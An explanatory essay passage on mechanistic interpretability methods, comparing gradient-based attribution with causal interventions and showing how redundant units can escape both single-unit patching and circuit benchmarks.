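Gradients save much less computation here than they usually do, because each feature needs its own backward pass. They are attractive because they are exact in the simplified model. But that model only approximates the original, so the researchers tested the graphs by perturbing features in the original model.

In one prompt, the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed a path from features for Dallas through features for Texas to the answer, "Austin". When they suppressed the Texas features, "Austin" became less likely. When they replaced those features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

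This is strong evidence that the model used "Texas" as an intermediate step. It is weaker evidence for the rest of the graph, because the interventions test only a few of its connections. The method also takes the attention weights as given, so the graphs can't show why the model attended to one word instead of another. The researchers reported that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

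### Is it enough to screen with gradients and confirm with interventions?

Many researchers now score every part with gradients and patch only those that score highly. Zhang and colleagues recommend this combination because gradients are fast but can't establish that a part is responsible for a behaviour. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, similarly treats gradient scores for connections as a way to select candidates for causal tests. For the model with 1,024 heads, scoring every head and patching a shortlist of 50 would take about 54 runs in total instead of 1,026, and would measure the effects of those 50 heads exactly.

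Dixit and colleagues favour more systematic perturbation because, they argue, integrated gradients and SHAP explain one output at a time and capture interactions between parts poorly. Lesioning many combinations of parts can reveal those interactions, but testing even a sample of combinations took almost nine days for Mixtral's 256 experts, and doing the same for every neuron in a large language model would be infeasible.

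The strength of their objection depends on how the parts interact. Suppose two units, A and B, are both 1, and the output is their sum but can't exceed 1:

output = min(1, A + B)

The sum is 2, well above the limit, so a small change to either unit has no effect. Both gradients are therefore zero, and neither unit reaches the shortlist. Removing one unit at a time would also miss them, as it did with the earlier redundant pairs, so real interventions share this problem.

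Some gradient methods can detect this kind of redundancy. If A and B rise together from 0 to 1, each has a gradient of 1 until their sum reaches the limit halfway, and a gradient of 0 after that. The average gradient for each unit is 0.5, which is also its Shapley value. The versions of attribution patching that average gradients while moving the whole input from one prompt to the other work similarly, since all the parts change together. This may be one reason they do well on circuit benchmarks.

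A researcher using such a method would shortlist both units. But if the researcher then patched them one at a time to confirm the result, neither patch would change the output, and the researcher might wrongly discard both.

Testing a whole circuit is safer. Benchmarks such as MIB keep the proposed circuit and ablate everything outside it, which is a very large multi-site lesion. This exposes a circuit that leaves out both A and B, because the output falls to 0, but a circuit that includes A and leaves out B still passes. Removing that circuit would not disable the behaviour, because B would still produce it.

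Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue more generally that a successful intervention doesn't identify a mechanism without further assumptions. For activation patching, they list three: the circuit includes every causal route, the patch doesn't activate a normally dormant route, and the chosen output measures the right behaviour. A circuit with A but not B violates the first assumption despite passing the test. They want researchers who make causal claims to state such assumptions, test at least one, and explain how their conclusions would change if the assumptions were false.

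Lin and Liu's argument is more convincing than their survey of the field. They report that none of 30 papers had a section on these assumptions, but the people who classified the papers saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they couldn't know what the main text said. A separate check of ten papers included the main text. None had a dedicated section, but six discussed some of their assumptions. Lin and Liu chose these ten deliberately and do not claim that they represent the field.

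Screening with gradients leaves researchers enough compute to test some combinations too. A shortlist of 50 heads contains 1,225 pairs, so patching every pair would take only slightly more compute than patching all 1,024 heads once, and would reveal backups and paradoxical effects within the shortlist. To look for backups outside the shortlist, a researcher could remove all 50 heads and see whether the behaviour survives.
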